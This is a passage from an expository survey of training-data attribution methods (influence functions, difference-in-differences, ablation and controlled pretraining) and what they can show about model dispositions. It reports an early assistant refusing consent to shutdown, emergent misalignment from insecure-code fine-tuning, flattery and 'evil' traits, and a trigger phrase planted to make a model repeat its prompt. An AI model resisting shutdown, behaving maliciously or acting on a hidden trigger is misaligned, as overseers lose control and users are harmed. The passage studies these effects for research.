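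The results also can't show that OpenAI used Books3 itself, because its models may have seen the same books in other pirate libraries. Jia and Nagaraj downloaded the text of every book in the sample, including those outside Books3, from one such library, LibGen. If OpenAI trained on LibGen too, its models may have seen many of the comparison books, and the estimate would be too low. If OpenAI trained on other pirate libraries that have their best coverage of the same years as Books3, the estimate would include their effect.

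The GPT results are still hard to explain without some training on a collection of books like Books3. They are the largest results and conflict least with the simpler comparison. The estimates for Claude and Gemini are much less certain.

### Following texts through a training run

Researchers with access to a model's checkpoints don't need an instrument, because they can measure how well the model predicts a text before and after training on it. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, as the model gets better at predicting all text. The difference-in-differences method, which economists often use, subtracts the improvement on texts that the model never saw. Lesci and colleagues write the estimate for a batch of texts that the model trains on at step *g*, measured at a later step *c*, as

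τ = [*Y*(*c*, batch) − *Y*(*g* − 1, batch)] − [*Y*(*c*, unseen) − *Y*(*g* − 1, unseen)],

where *Y* is the average log-probability that the model gives to the texts. Suppose it rises from −2.60 to −2.45 for the batch and from −2.50 to −2.40 for the unseen texts (invented figures, per token). The estimated effect is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05. A comparison at the end alone would give −0.05 and wrongly suggest that training on the batch had done harm, when the batch was just harder to predict from the start.

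The main assumption is that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. This is weaker than assuming the groups are alike, and it can hold even if one group is harder. It could still fail if, for example, the model also trained on near-copies of the unseen texts. Lesci and colleagues reduced that risk by using Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile.

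In one study of the Pythia models, larger models memorized more and retained it for longer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization. In the larger ones, much of the memorization had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, and the models remembered the most recent batches best. The pattern in a 410-million-parameter model also predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter one, which gives some support to the premise that findings transfer between models, at least within one family and for memorization. The method gives averages for whole batches and can't show the effect of a single document. It also requires checkpoints and the order of the training data, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

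Wei and colleagues removed the need for this assumption by choosing at random which texts to insert in Hubble's training data and how often. The texts included book passages, biographies and benchmark questions, and made up only 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token training corpus. Because the choice was random, popularity and difficulty can't explain why a model remembers one group of texts better than another. One training run contained many such experiments, so to check whether the types of text had affected one another, they also trained three models with only one type of inserted text each. They found little sign that they had.

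The same number of copies of a text led to less memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The finished model hadn't memorized texts that the researchers inserted only in the first quarter of training, but inserting them only in the last quarter led to more memorization than inserting them throughout. Because corpus size and timing also matter, the number of copies in an open replica is a poor guide even to what a model has memorized.

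### Why recall doesn't reach a disposition

These methods can show that a model probably saw a text, and the better designs can show that training on the text improved the model's recall of it. Better recall doesn't imply that the model will act differently in new situations. For example, a model could learn to recite a fawning letter and still give users honest criticism of their poems.

Hubble provides some direct evidence that memorizing answers may not help a model with similar questions. Wei and colleagues inserted questions and answers from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into the training data. The models memorized these questions but didn't get better at the task. They did worse on slightly altered versions of memorized questions than on completely new ones. Memorization also didn't help when the test used a different format from the inserted text. Researchers therefore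 can't assume that training a model on a flattering reply makes it flatter people about other things.

Counterfactual memorization, like any method that removes documents one at a time, also misses causes that are duplicated across documents. If a model learned to flatter from a very large number of similar web replies, each reply would score near zero even though together they caused the flattery.

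A text may have a lasting effect on a model even after the model forgets it. The Hubble models forgot passages that appeared only early in training, but a model might forget every flattering reply in its training data and still flatter users. To test this, researchers would have to remove the whole class of text from the training data and measure the model's behaviour in new conversations instead of its recall of a text.

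## Influence functions: tracing an output to training documents

With influence functions, a researcher starts from something the model did, such as praising a bad poem, and calculates a score for each training document that estimates how much that document contributed. Unlike removing a class of text and retraining, this doesn't require guessing which class matters or paying for another training run. Statisticians have used the technique since the 1970s to find out how much a fitted model depends on individual data points.

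### Deriving the score

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation for language models. Let *L*(*z*, *θ*) be the loss on document *z*, which measures how badly a model with weights *θ* predicts it. In the classical setting, training finds the weights *θ*\* with the lowest average loss over *N* documents. Now give one document an extra weight ε. The best weights become a function of ε:

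*θ*\*(ε) = argmin_*θ* (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) + ε*L*(*z*, *θ*).

Setting ε to 1/*N* adds one copy of the document, and setting it to −1/*N* removes an existing copy. Finding *θ*\*(ε) exactly would require retraining the model. The influence function is a shortcut that uses only the rate at which *θ*\*(ε) changes at ε = 0.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

(1/*N*) Σ ∇*L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*\*(ε)) + ε∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*(ε)) = 0.

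Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H · d*θ*\*/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*) = 0, and therefore

d*θ*\*/dε = −H⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*).

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss with respect to the weights. It measures how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. If the average loss curves steeply in some direction, adding one document moves the weights very little in that direction.

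Let *f*(*θ*) be the behaviour of interest, such as the log-probability of a flattering reply to a particular poem. Researchers call the prompt and reply together the query. By the chain rule, the influence of the document on the query is

−∇*f*(*θ*\*)ᵀ H⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, *θ*\*),

and the predicted change in *f* is ε times this number. A document gets a high score if the change in weights that would help the model predict the document would also make the flattering reply more likely.

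### A mean fitted to three numbers

A simple example is a model with one weight, fitted to three "documents" with the values 2, 4 and 9. If the loss is ½(*θ* − *z*)², the best weight is the mean, 5, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so d*θ*\*/dε = 4. Removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3, so the formula predicts a new mean of 5 − 4/3 ≈ 3.67. The actual new mean, of 2 and 4, is 3.

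The prediction is wrong because the formula assumes the result changes linearly with ε, while the true value, (5 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), does not. The error is large only because the 9 is a third of the data. With a million values, the predicted change from removing one of them would be off by one part in a million. But the error is large again when a researcher adds up the scores of a large group to predict the effect of removing it. For a fifth of the values, the sum is only four-fifths of the true change.

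Now score a document with the value 12, which was never in the data. Its gradient is −7, so d*θ*\*/dε = 7.

| Change | Predicted mean | True mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 9 | 3.67 | 3 |
| Add a 12 | 7.33 | 6.75 |
| "Remove" a 12 | 2.67 | None, since there is no 12 to remove |

The formula produces a number in the last row, as it does in the others, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the model trained on the document. Suppose a researcher has the weights of a model with a hidden corpus and scores documents from the Pile as a stand-in. A document that the developer never used will still get a score. That score estimates what would happen if the developer added the document, since it had no effect on the actual model. The researcher usually can't tell which of the high-scoring documents were in the hidden corpus, so the scores can support a claim about addition, but not one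 about removal or source.

Even the claim about addition is less secure for a neural network than in the example. H is an average over the training documents, so a researcher without the hidden corpus has to estimate it from the stand-in too. This makes no difference for a mean, where H is 1 for any data, but in a neural network H depends on the data.

### What the score estimates in a large network

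For a model with 52 billion weights, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The derivation also assumes that there is a single best set of weights and that training reached it. Neither is true of a large network, because many sets of weights fit the data equally well and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that H may then have no usable inverse, which would leave the formula undefined.

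Researchers therefore replace H with a better-behaved matrix, G + *λ*I. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as changing linearly with the weights, and *λ* is a small constant, called damping, that guarantees an inverse. To reduce the computation, Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It handles each layer separately and builds its matrix from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to about two million. EK-FAC also corrects the matrix's scale in each direction. The researchers then compute the query's half of the formula once and multiply it by the gradient of each candidate document.

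These repairs change what the score means. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what the repaired formula approximates:

*θ*(ε) = argmin_*θ* (1/*N*) Σ *D*ᵢ(*θ*, *θ*ˢ) + ε*L*(*z*, *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ*ˢ‖².

Here *θ*ˢ are the weights of the finished model, and *D*ᵢ (a Bregman divergence) measures how far the new predictions on document *i* are from the old ones. Bae and colleagues call this function the proximal Bregman response function. For a removal, ε is negative, and the function describes how the finished model changes when it is made slightly worse at predicting one document while its other predictions and its weights stay close to their original values.

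They tested the difference on small image classifiers. For each network, they deleted one random training example at a time, 20 times in all, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the change under three procedures. The table gives the correlations for networks trained to classify handwritten digits.

| Network | Training again from scratch | Training on from the finished weights | Local edit |
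|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the effect of a local edit, which is not the effect they are usually used to estimate. They consider the local edit good enough for jobs such as finding mislabelled examples. It is the wrong comparison for a causal claim about how a disposition arose, because a treatment effect compares complete training runs. Part of the poor match in the first column may be noise, since a single deletion has a tiny effect that random differences between two runs can easily hide. Larger deletions would stand out from the noise, but the error of the straight-line approximation rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed more examples at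 once.

Early results on language models were also poor. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did badly on most of their tasks. They attributed this to approximation errors, fine-tuning runs that may not have converged and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also describes the original form of influence functions as performing poorly in practice, and presents the local edit as one classical way to avoid its unrealistic assumptions.

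### An assistant that didn't want to be shut down

Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was an exchange in which a user asked an early assistant whether it consented to being shut down, and the assistant answered that it enjoyed living and learning and did not consent.

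For the smallest model, the top passages only shared words with the reply. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution, and another was about a government in Israel with "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew can't stay. The second described a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. A researcher counting passages about AI and shutdown would not have included the desert passage. The method's ability to suggest such sources is probably the best argument for it.

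Grosse and colleagues took these results as evidence that the assistant was imitating characters it had read about rather than planning for its own survival. They call the evidence against planning weak because, if the model had learned to plan from a very large number of documents, the influence would be spread too thinly for any one of them to reach the top of the ranking. The same limitation applies to dispositions in general, so a ranking of documents is better at revealing imitation of a few vivid passages than a habit learned from many documents.

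The scores were small, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For a query about an AI that makes paperclips, the passage the researchers print for the largest model scored 0.075, which would raise the reply's probability by about 8%. These outputs came from many documents together. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

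The shutdown result calls for caution for several reasons. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but the researchers calculated influence on smaller models that had only been pretrained. They say the scores therefore bear on why the assistant could give such a reply, not on why it did. They searched only part of the training data and left out passages whose influence came from just a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. Leaving them out will have made the lists look more sensible than the raw rankings. The researchers also checked their scores against the local edit and did not retrain.

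Grosse and colleagues also scored made-up sentences. This is a sound use of the method because the question is how adding such a sentence to the training data would affect the output. The query was "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences scored high as long as the name came after the description of the office. When the name came first, the score fell, and deleting the description made almost no further difference. A keyword count would score both orders the same. But the researchers warn that full training might transfer knowledge from one order to the other in ways that a local method can't detect.

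### Passages that state a fact and passages that change an answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched an entire pretraining corpus in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which has 365 million passages, and developed a new scoring method. The method, TrackStar, compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and scales all gradients to the same length, so that long passages don't dominate. The compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

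They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, on 5,415 facts such as the country of a particular college. For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it. Then they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They ran the comparison twice, once with 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences as the candidates and once with all of C4.

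| Candidates | Method | Facts stated in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| All of C4 | Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| All of C4 | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar was more than twice as good at finding passages that change the model's answer. Even Wikipedia sentences known to contain the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%. Many of the influential passages seem to make a certain kind of answer more likely. For example, when the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. Others look like errors, such as the blurb for a comedy podcast that was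 the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

This result is evidence against assuming that a model says something because many passages in its corpus say it. It is less clear that TrackStar found the true causes. The test takes one training step at the end of training, and a gradient score roughly predicts the effect of such a step, so the test favours gradient methods. It also measures only the effect of training a finished model on an additional passage. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned some very common facts early on, in which case the passages that taught them would have little effect by the end and would score low. In the first half of the experiment, the candidates were a set of Wikipedia sentences, but the model had trained on C4 instead. Those scores, like scores for a stand-in corpus, can only estimate the effect of adding a passage.

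### Do high scores pick out the right property?

A high-scoring document may share something with the query other than the property the researcher cares about. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Under the Influence*. They split a corpus into sentences with and without a certain property, trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without it, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. They could be fairly confident that this model had learned those answers from the sentences with the property. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property.

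The models were of the GPT-2 type and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical. At best, the following shares of the top ten had the property:

| Property | Example | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | About 50% |
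| Words that need a negation | "I'm not playing anymore" | About 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts (model trained on Common Corpus) | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts (model trained on Wikipedia) | The same | 26% |

Keyword search found sentences with reflexive pronouns 100% of the time, presumably because comparing "himself" with "herself" reduces the task to searching for one word. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the rest.

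Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the property. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model with "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top ten named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to the scaling step, which gives short texts as much weight as long ones.

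The results for facts are also relevant to co-occurrence counts. For every fact the Wikipedia model answered correctly, the researchers removed all the sentences they could find that named both things the fact connects, and many that named only one. The full model answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the corpus covered well, and the model trained without those sentences still got roughly 400 of the 660 right. Some of those 400 must be good guesses among the listed answers, and the filter will have missed some relevant sentences. Even so, the model could often answer correctly without training on text that mentioned both things together.

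Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model per condition and scored a sample of 5 million sentences. They also chose properties that they expected a model to learn from specific sentences. A model is much less likely to learn a disposition such as flattery that way, so the shares in the table probably overstate how well the method would find its sources. For reflexives and negation, the scores were useful only when the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on the wrong version of the test sentence from its influence on the right one. It would make sense to trace flattery similarly, by comparing a flattering and an honest reply to the same poem, so that influence on poetry in general cancels out.

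Different scoring methods also rank training documents differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from another model, or shared words. They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and used every method to score 1,000 random documents per model. The rankings from gradient methods and embedding methods had almost no correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family. Across families, it passed 65% only between shared-word and embedding methods.

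Even the gradient methods agreed only partly. Scores with and without the Hessian correction predicted each other's pairwise choices well, but the correlation between their full rankings was negligible. This can happen because the prediction test fits a separate rule for each query, and the rule may reverse the order. Two methods can therefore pass the test while disagreeing about which documents help and which harm. The study has no independent measure of the right answer, so it can't show which method is best. Anyone who reports the "most influential documents" for a behaviour should say which method produced the list. Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could try several methods and report the one that supports the claim they want to make.

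### Emergent misalignment

The most relevant test for dispositions concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in general. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned assistants to write code with security holes. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes, the assistants also began to give toxic and harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear when the training examples contained secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational.

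This finding is a problem for explaining a disposition by counting examples in the training data. Someone looking for the source of an assistant's malice would search for malicious text and not think to count security holes. The control with educational code poses an equal problem, because the same kind of code had a different effect depending on the request around it.

In September 2026, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used influence scores to strengthen and weaken the misalignment that results from training on bad advice. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and did the same with advice on cars and education. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to put out burning oil. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to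 9, and the researchers counted anything below 3 as misaligned. Training on the career advice raised the share of misaligned answers from less than 5% to about 45%.

They scored each training example by how much it pushed the model towards its misaligned answers and away from its aligned ones. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again, with 12 runs for each condition:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
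|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |
| The most harmful 20%, according to a safety classifier | About 45% |
| The least harmful 20%, according to the classifier | About 47% |

In a second experiment, they trained on one-tenth of the data at a time. The misalignment rate was 20 percentage points higher with the most influential tenth than with a random tenth, and 20 points lower with the least influential tenth. This is strong evidence that influence scores can measure something real about a disposition, at least in fine-tuning, and it is hard to reconcile with the blanket pessimism of Li and colleagues. The scores also captured something that a harmfulness classifier missed, although the classifier did about as well as the scores when half of the training data was good advice.

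*Concept Influence* (2026) applies the same check to sycophancy and to a trait the researchers call "evil", with datasets that include insecure code, bad medical advice and mistakes in school mathematics. It too reports that some examples within a bad dataset do more harm than others. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the study also found that the usual score, which is based on the loss on particular answers, tends to pick out examples related to the query's general subject, while a score based on the concept itself finds the trait more directly.

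Paulo and colleagues couldn't explain why some examples mattered more. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence. They could use the influence scores to decide which examples to remove, but they had no explanation they could apply to a new dataset.

### Adding up the scores of many documents

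The same experiment shows why a ranking of documents can miss the cause of a disposition. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad advice left nearly nine-tenths of the original misalignment. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. So almost any small part of the dataset is sufficient but not necessary to produce the effect. The effect is overdetermined, as it was with the flattering web text and example dialogues, which were each sufficient on their own.

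Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of single documents don't sum to the effect of a group. They also treat removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the mixture as separate questions, so an estimate for one can't be used for another. Their main example is an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who tried to reduce toxicity in a small Pythia model trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text.

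Coalson and colleagues found that the document scores mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When they scored individual tokens and kept the model from learning from about 2% of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency. Document scores can therefore fail even when the behaviour comes from identifiable text, because the document is the wrong unit to score.

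### Using another model's scores

With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, researchers can score the documents it was trained on. With an open-weight model such as Llama 3.1, they can score public documents, but only as possible additions to the training data. With a closed model, they can't calculate a score, because every part of the formula requires the weights. They can only score documents for an open model and assume that the closed one would respond the same way.

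Paulo and colleagues tested that assumption on Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Every model they fine-tuned on bad advice became misaligned, which supports the assumption that the effect of a whole dataset transfers between models. Scores for how much each example mattered were much less consistent across models. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and educational advice, it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only a small part of the difference between models. Filtering Olmo's training data with another model's scores usually still worked, but less well than with Olmo's own. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes.

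A closed assistant differs from these models in size, data and post-training, so its agreement with them is probably no better. An open model's list of influential documents is therefore a poor guide to which documents shaped a closed model. The list is more useful as a source of hypotheses about the effects of kinds of text, such as stories about machines that plead for their lives. Researchers can then test these hypotheses by changing the training data.

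## Retraining on altered data: ablation and controlled pretraining

To change the training data and train again, researchers use three main designs.

| Design | What the researchers change | What they hold fixed | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Any documents in the corpus | Architecture, settings and the remaining text | The effect on the finished model |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | Documents in one stretch of training | Everything before that stretch, and the other documents in it | The effect at the end of the stretch |
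| Inserting new text | A small share of the text in a run | Starting weights, data order and nearly all of the text | The effect of the new text minus that of the text it replaced |

### Removing documents and starting again

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that named both the subject and the answer of questions from TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions, and then ran an experiment to check what they found. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the matching documents were those that mention Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters and a public corpus, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents matched, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

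Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues argued against this because, on another set of questions, people did best when few documents matched. But those people could read the relevant background text, so their scores are poor evidence of how hard a fact is to remember.

The experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and chose 100 questions from each range of matching-document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). They then deleted every matching document, about 30% of C4, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many matching documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

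This makes it likely that the matching documents help a model answer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers didn't replace the deleted text, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. They tried to allow for this by testing only questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower those scores too. Subtracting the decline on questions that kept their documents would have been better. They also deleted a lot of irrelevant text. Of 300 matched documents they read, 40% contained nothing relevant to the question.

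Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents matching each question in five public corpora, including C4, the Pile and OpenWebText, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora. The ranking of facts is probably similar in a hidden web corpus, so a public corpus is a fairly good stand-in for studying facts. Kandpal and colleagues used OpenWebText as a stand-in for GPT-3's hidden corpus, but put those results in an appendix because of the extra sources of error.

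### Rewriting a stretch of training

In *Rewriting History*, the researchers replaced documents instead of deleting them, which keeps the run the same length. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and followed these steps:

1. Choose facts, such as that Athens is the capital of Greece, that the model first gets right at a certain checkpoint and still gets right at later ones.
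2. Search the stretch of training text just before that checkpoint for documents that name both Greece and Athens.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly the same number of tokens as the originals.
4. Go back to the checkpoint at the start of the stretch and train through it again, with the same settings and the other documents in the same order.
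5. Do this five times with the altered text and five times with the original, and compare the average accuracy on the chosen facts.

The stretches came early in training, when the models learn most of these facts. They lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger.

Replacing the documents that named both things (0.5 to 4.7% of the documents) lowered accuracy, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. The co-occurrences were therefore one cause of the learning, but not the only one. When the researchers replaced every document that named either thing (17.3 to 43.7% of the documents), the models didn't learn the facts at all.

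The researchers also moved documents that named both things in a fact from the next stretch of training into the current one. The models then learned more of the facts early, though not all of them. The researchers also replaced documents with ones about the same relation between different things, such as another country and its capital. This lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with unrelated documents, so the specific pair of names matters, not just discussion of capitals in general.

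The models may have kept some of their accuracy because they had already seen the pairs. The smaller model had trained on unaltered text for at least 1,500 steps before the altered text began. Earlier exposure is probably not the full explanation, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed such sentences from an entire corpus and their model still got many of the facts right.

The result of removing every mention is harder to interpret. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, which is evidence against general damage to the model. But a model trained for a while on text that never mentions Greece might get the question wrong because it has become worse at processing the name, even if none of the removed documents helped it link Greece to Athens.

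For questions without a pair of names to search for, the researchers replaced the 1,000 documents per question that scored highest in a search. On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing the documents found by keyword search lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to 48%, and replacing those found by a search based on text embeddings lowered it to 59%. Always giving the most common answer would score 25%. But the searches were imprecise. GPT-5 classified between 10% and 61% of the top matches as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the search method and the question set.

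This problem would be harder for a researcher studying flattery. If removing the documents that a classifier labels as flattering has little effect on the model's behavior, the classifier may have missed the documents that influence it.

The researchers also found that repeating a stretch of training with the same text and starting weights gave different results, which they attribute to small variations in how GPUs share the computation. For the question sets, they had chosen questions that the original run answered correctly, but identical reruns got only 78 to 90% of them right. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the larger model scored 65% after training on the altered text. That looks like a 35-point loss compared with the original run, but it is only 13 points below the identical reruns, which averaged 78%.

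### Inserting material for ten experiments

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed for experiments that insert new text by running ten of them in a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. They used the same starting weights and batches of text as an existing run, except for the 3.7 billion tokens they changed. Training took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs.

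The researchers reproduced findings from five earlier studies. For example, inserting benchmark questions into the training text four times raised the model's score on them by about 1 point compared with similar new questions, and inserting them 144 times raised it by 19 points. The model also learned to repeat its prompt when it saw a secret trigger phrase. In a new experiment, they replaced 0.09% of the training text with artificial mathematics problems. The model got much better at problems of that type, including some that needed more steps than any it had trained on.

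These results are valid only if the experiments didn't disturb one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for such interference with short test runs and detected none. Each run started from a checkpoint of the original model, lasted 100 steps and replaced about 1% of the text with the material for one experiment. To judge whether a change in a score was larger than chance, they compared it with how much that score fluctuated over 2,000 steps of ordinary training. Repeating the test on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave the same result.

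The check might miss an interaction that builds up slowly over 100,000 steps and does not appear in 100. Bordt and Pawelczyk also had to leave out one experiment, which tested whether a model can complete texts it never saw word for word. That experiment requires certain texts to be absent from the whole run, and the checkpoint had already trained on them.

The same problem affects many claims about removing data. Resuming training from a late checkpoint can't show what a model would be like if it had never been trained on flattering text, because the checkpoint has already been trained on a great deal of it. König and colleagues therefore classify resuming from a checkpoint as a proxy treatment.

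### Changing one passage

*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, August 2026) measured the effect of a single passage by training 32 small GPT-2 models, each with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of OpenWebText. Speck and Shepard trained four models with each of eight seeds. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of that step's 256 blocks of text for three of the four models. The first replacement block contained a true passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. The second contained a passage about an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and the third contained random characters. The fourth model, the twin, kept the original text. Pairing each altered model with its twin gave 24 pairs of runs that were identical up to the replacement.

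Speck and Shepard tested each passage by comparing the models that had seen it with the models that had seen the other passage. Fifty steps after the replacement, the models that had seen a passage gave its tokens about 4% higher probability on average (a difference of 0.039 nats for the invented passage and 0.044 for the true one). This held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage.

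The evidence of forgetting is stronger for the invented passage. Speck and Shepard calculated that they could reliably detect a final difference of 0.025 nats for that passage, so they would probably have noticed if the early effect had lasted. For the true passage, the smallest difference they could reliably detect was 0.079 nats, which is larger than the early effect, so they might have missed the effect even if it hadn't faded.

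*Rewriting History* measured accuracy at the end of the altered stretch. Given these results, some of the differences it found might have faded with further training, though a passage that appears only once is an extreme case.

The distance between the final weights of each altered model and its twin was 44% of the distance between two models trained with different seeds. The random characters moved the weights as far as the readable passages did. However, the altered models and their twins predicted text about equally well. Averaging the weights of a pair produced a model that was only slightly worse, while averaging two models with different seeds produced one that was nearly useless. A large change in weights is therefore poor evidence that a text changed a model's behaviour.

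One pair of runs with the same seed is not enough to isolate the effect of the altered text. Even a small change to the text alters the course of training, so the two finished models will differ partly because of the text's content and partly because of chance. Researchers need several pairs to separate the two effects.

### How much training runs differ by chance

Differences in average test scores between runs can be small. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Average accuracy was mostly stable, although two of the ten largest models were outliers whose training loss had suddenly spiked. But two models of the same size often got different questions right. Their agreement on individual answers was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

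Measures of gender bias, which are closer to dispositions, varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this variation comes from small, unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences in bias. Either way, a researcher who trained one model on the original data and one on altered data could easily mistake the variation for an effect of the altered data.

Fixing only the starting weights or only the data order doesn't reduce the variation between training runs much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss over five runs of a 300-million-parameter model was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

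Some abilities vary much more between training runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tests whether results split into two clusters near the size at which models begin to succeed at a task. The researchers reset the last layers of small Qwen models to random values and continued training them, 80 times for each data mixture. As *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) summarizes the finding, some models of a given size solve a task reliably and others fail completely. Larger models succeed more often.

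If a disposition behaves this way, a few runs can be badly misleading. Suppose 40% of runs produce a model that flatters, whether or not the training data includes a certain kind of text. If a researcher trains three models with the text and three without, there is about a 21% chance that one group will have at least two more flattering models than the other, which would look like a very large effect.

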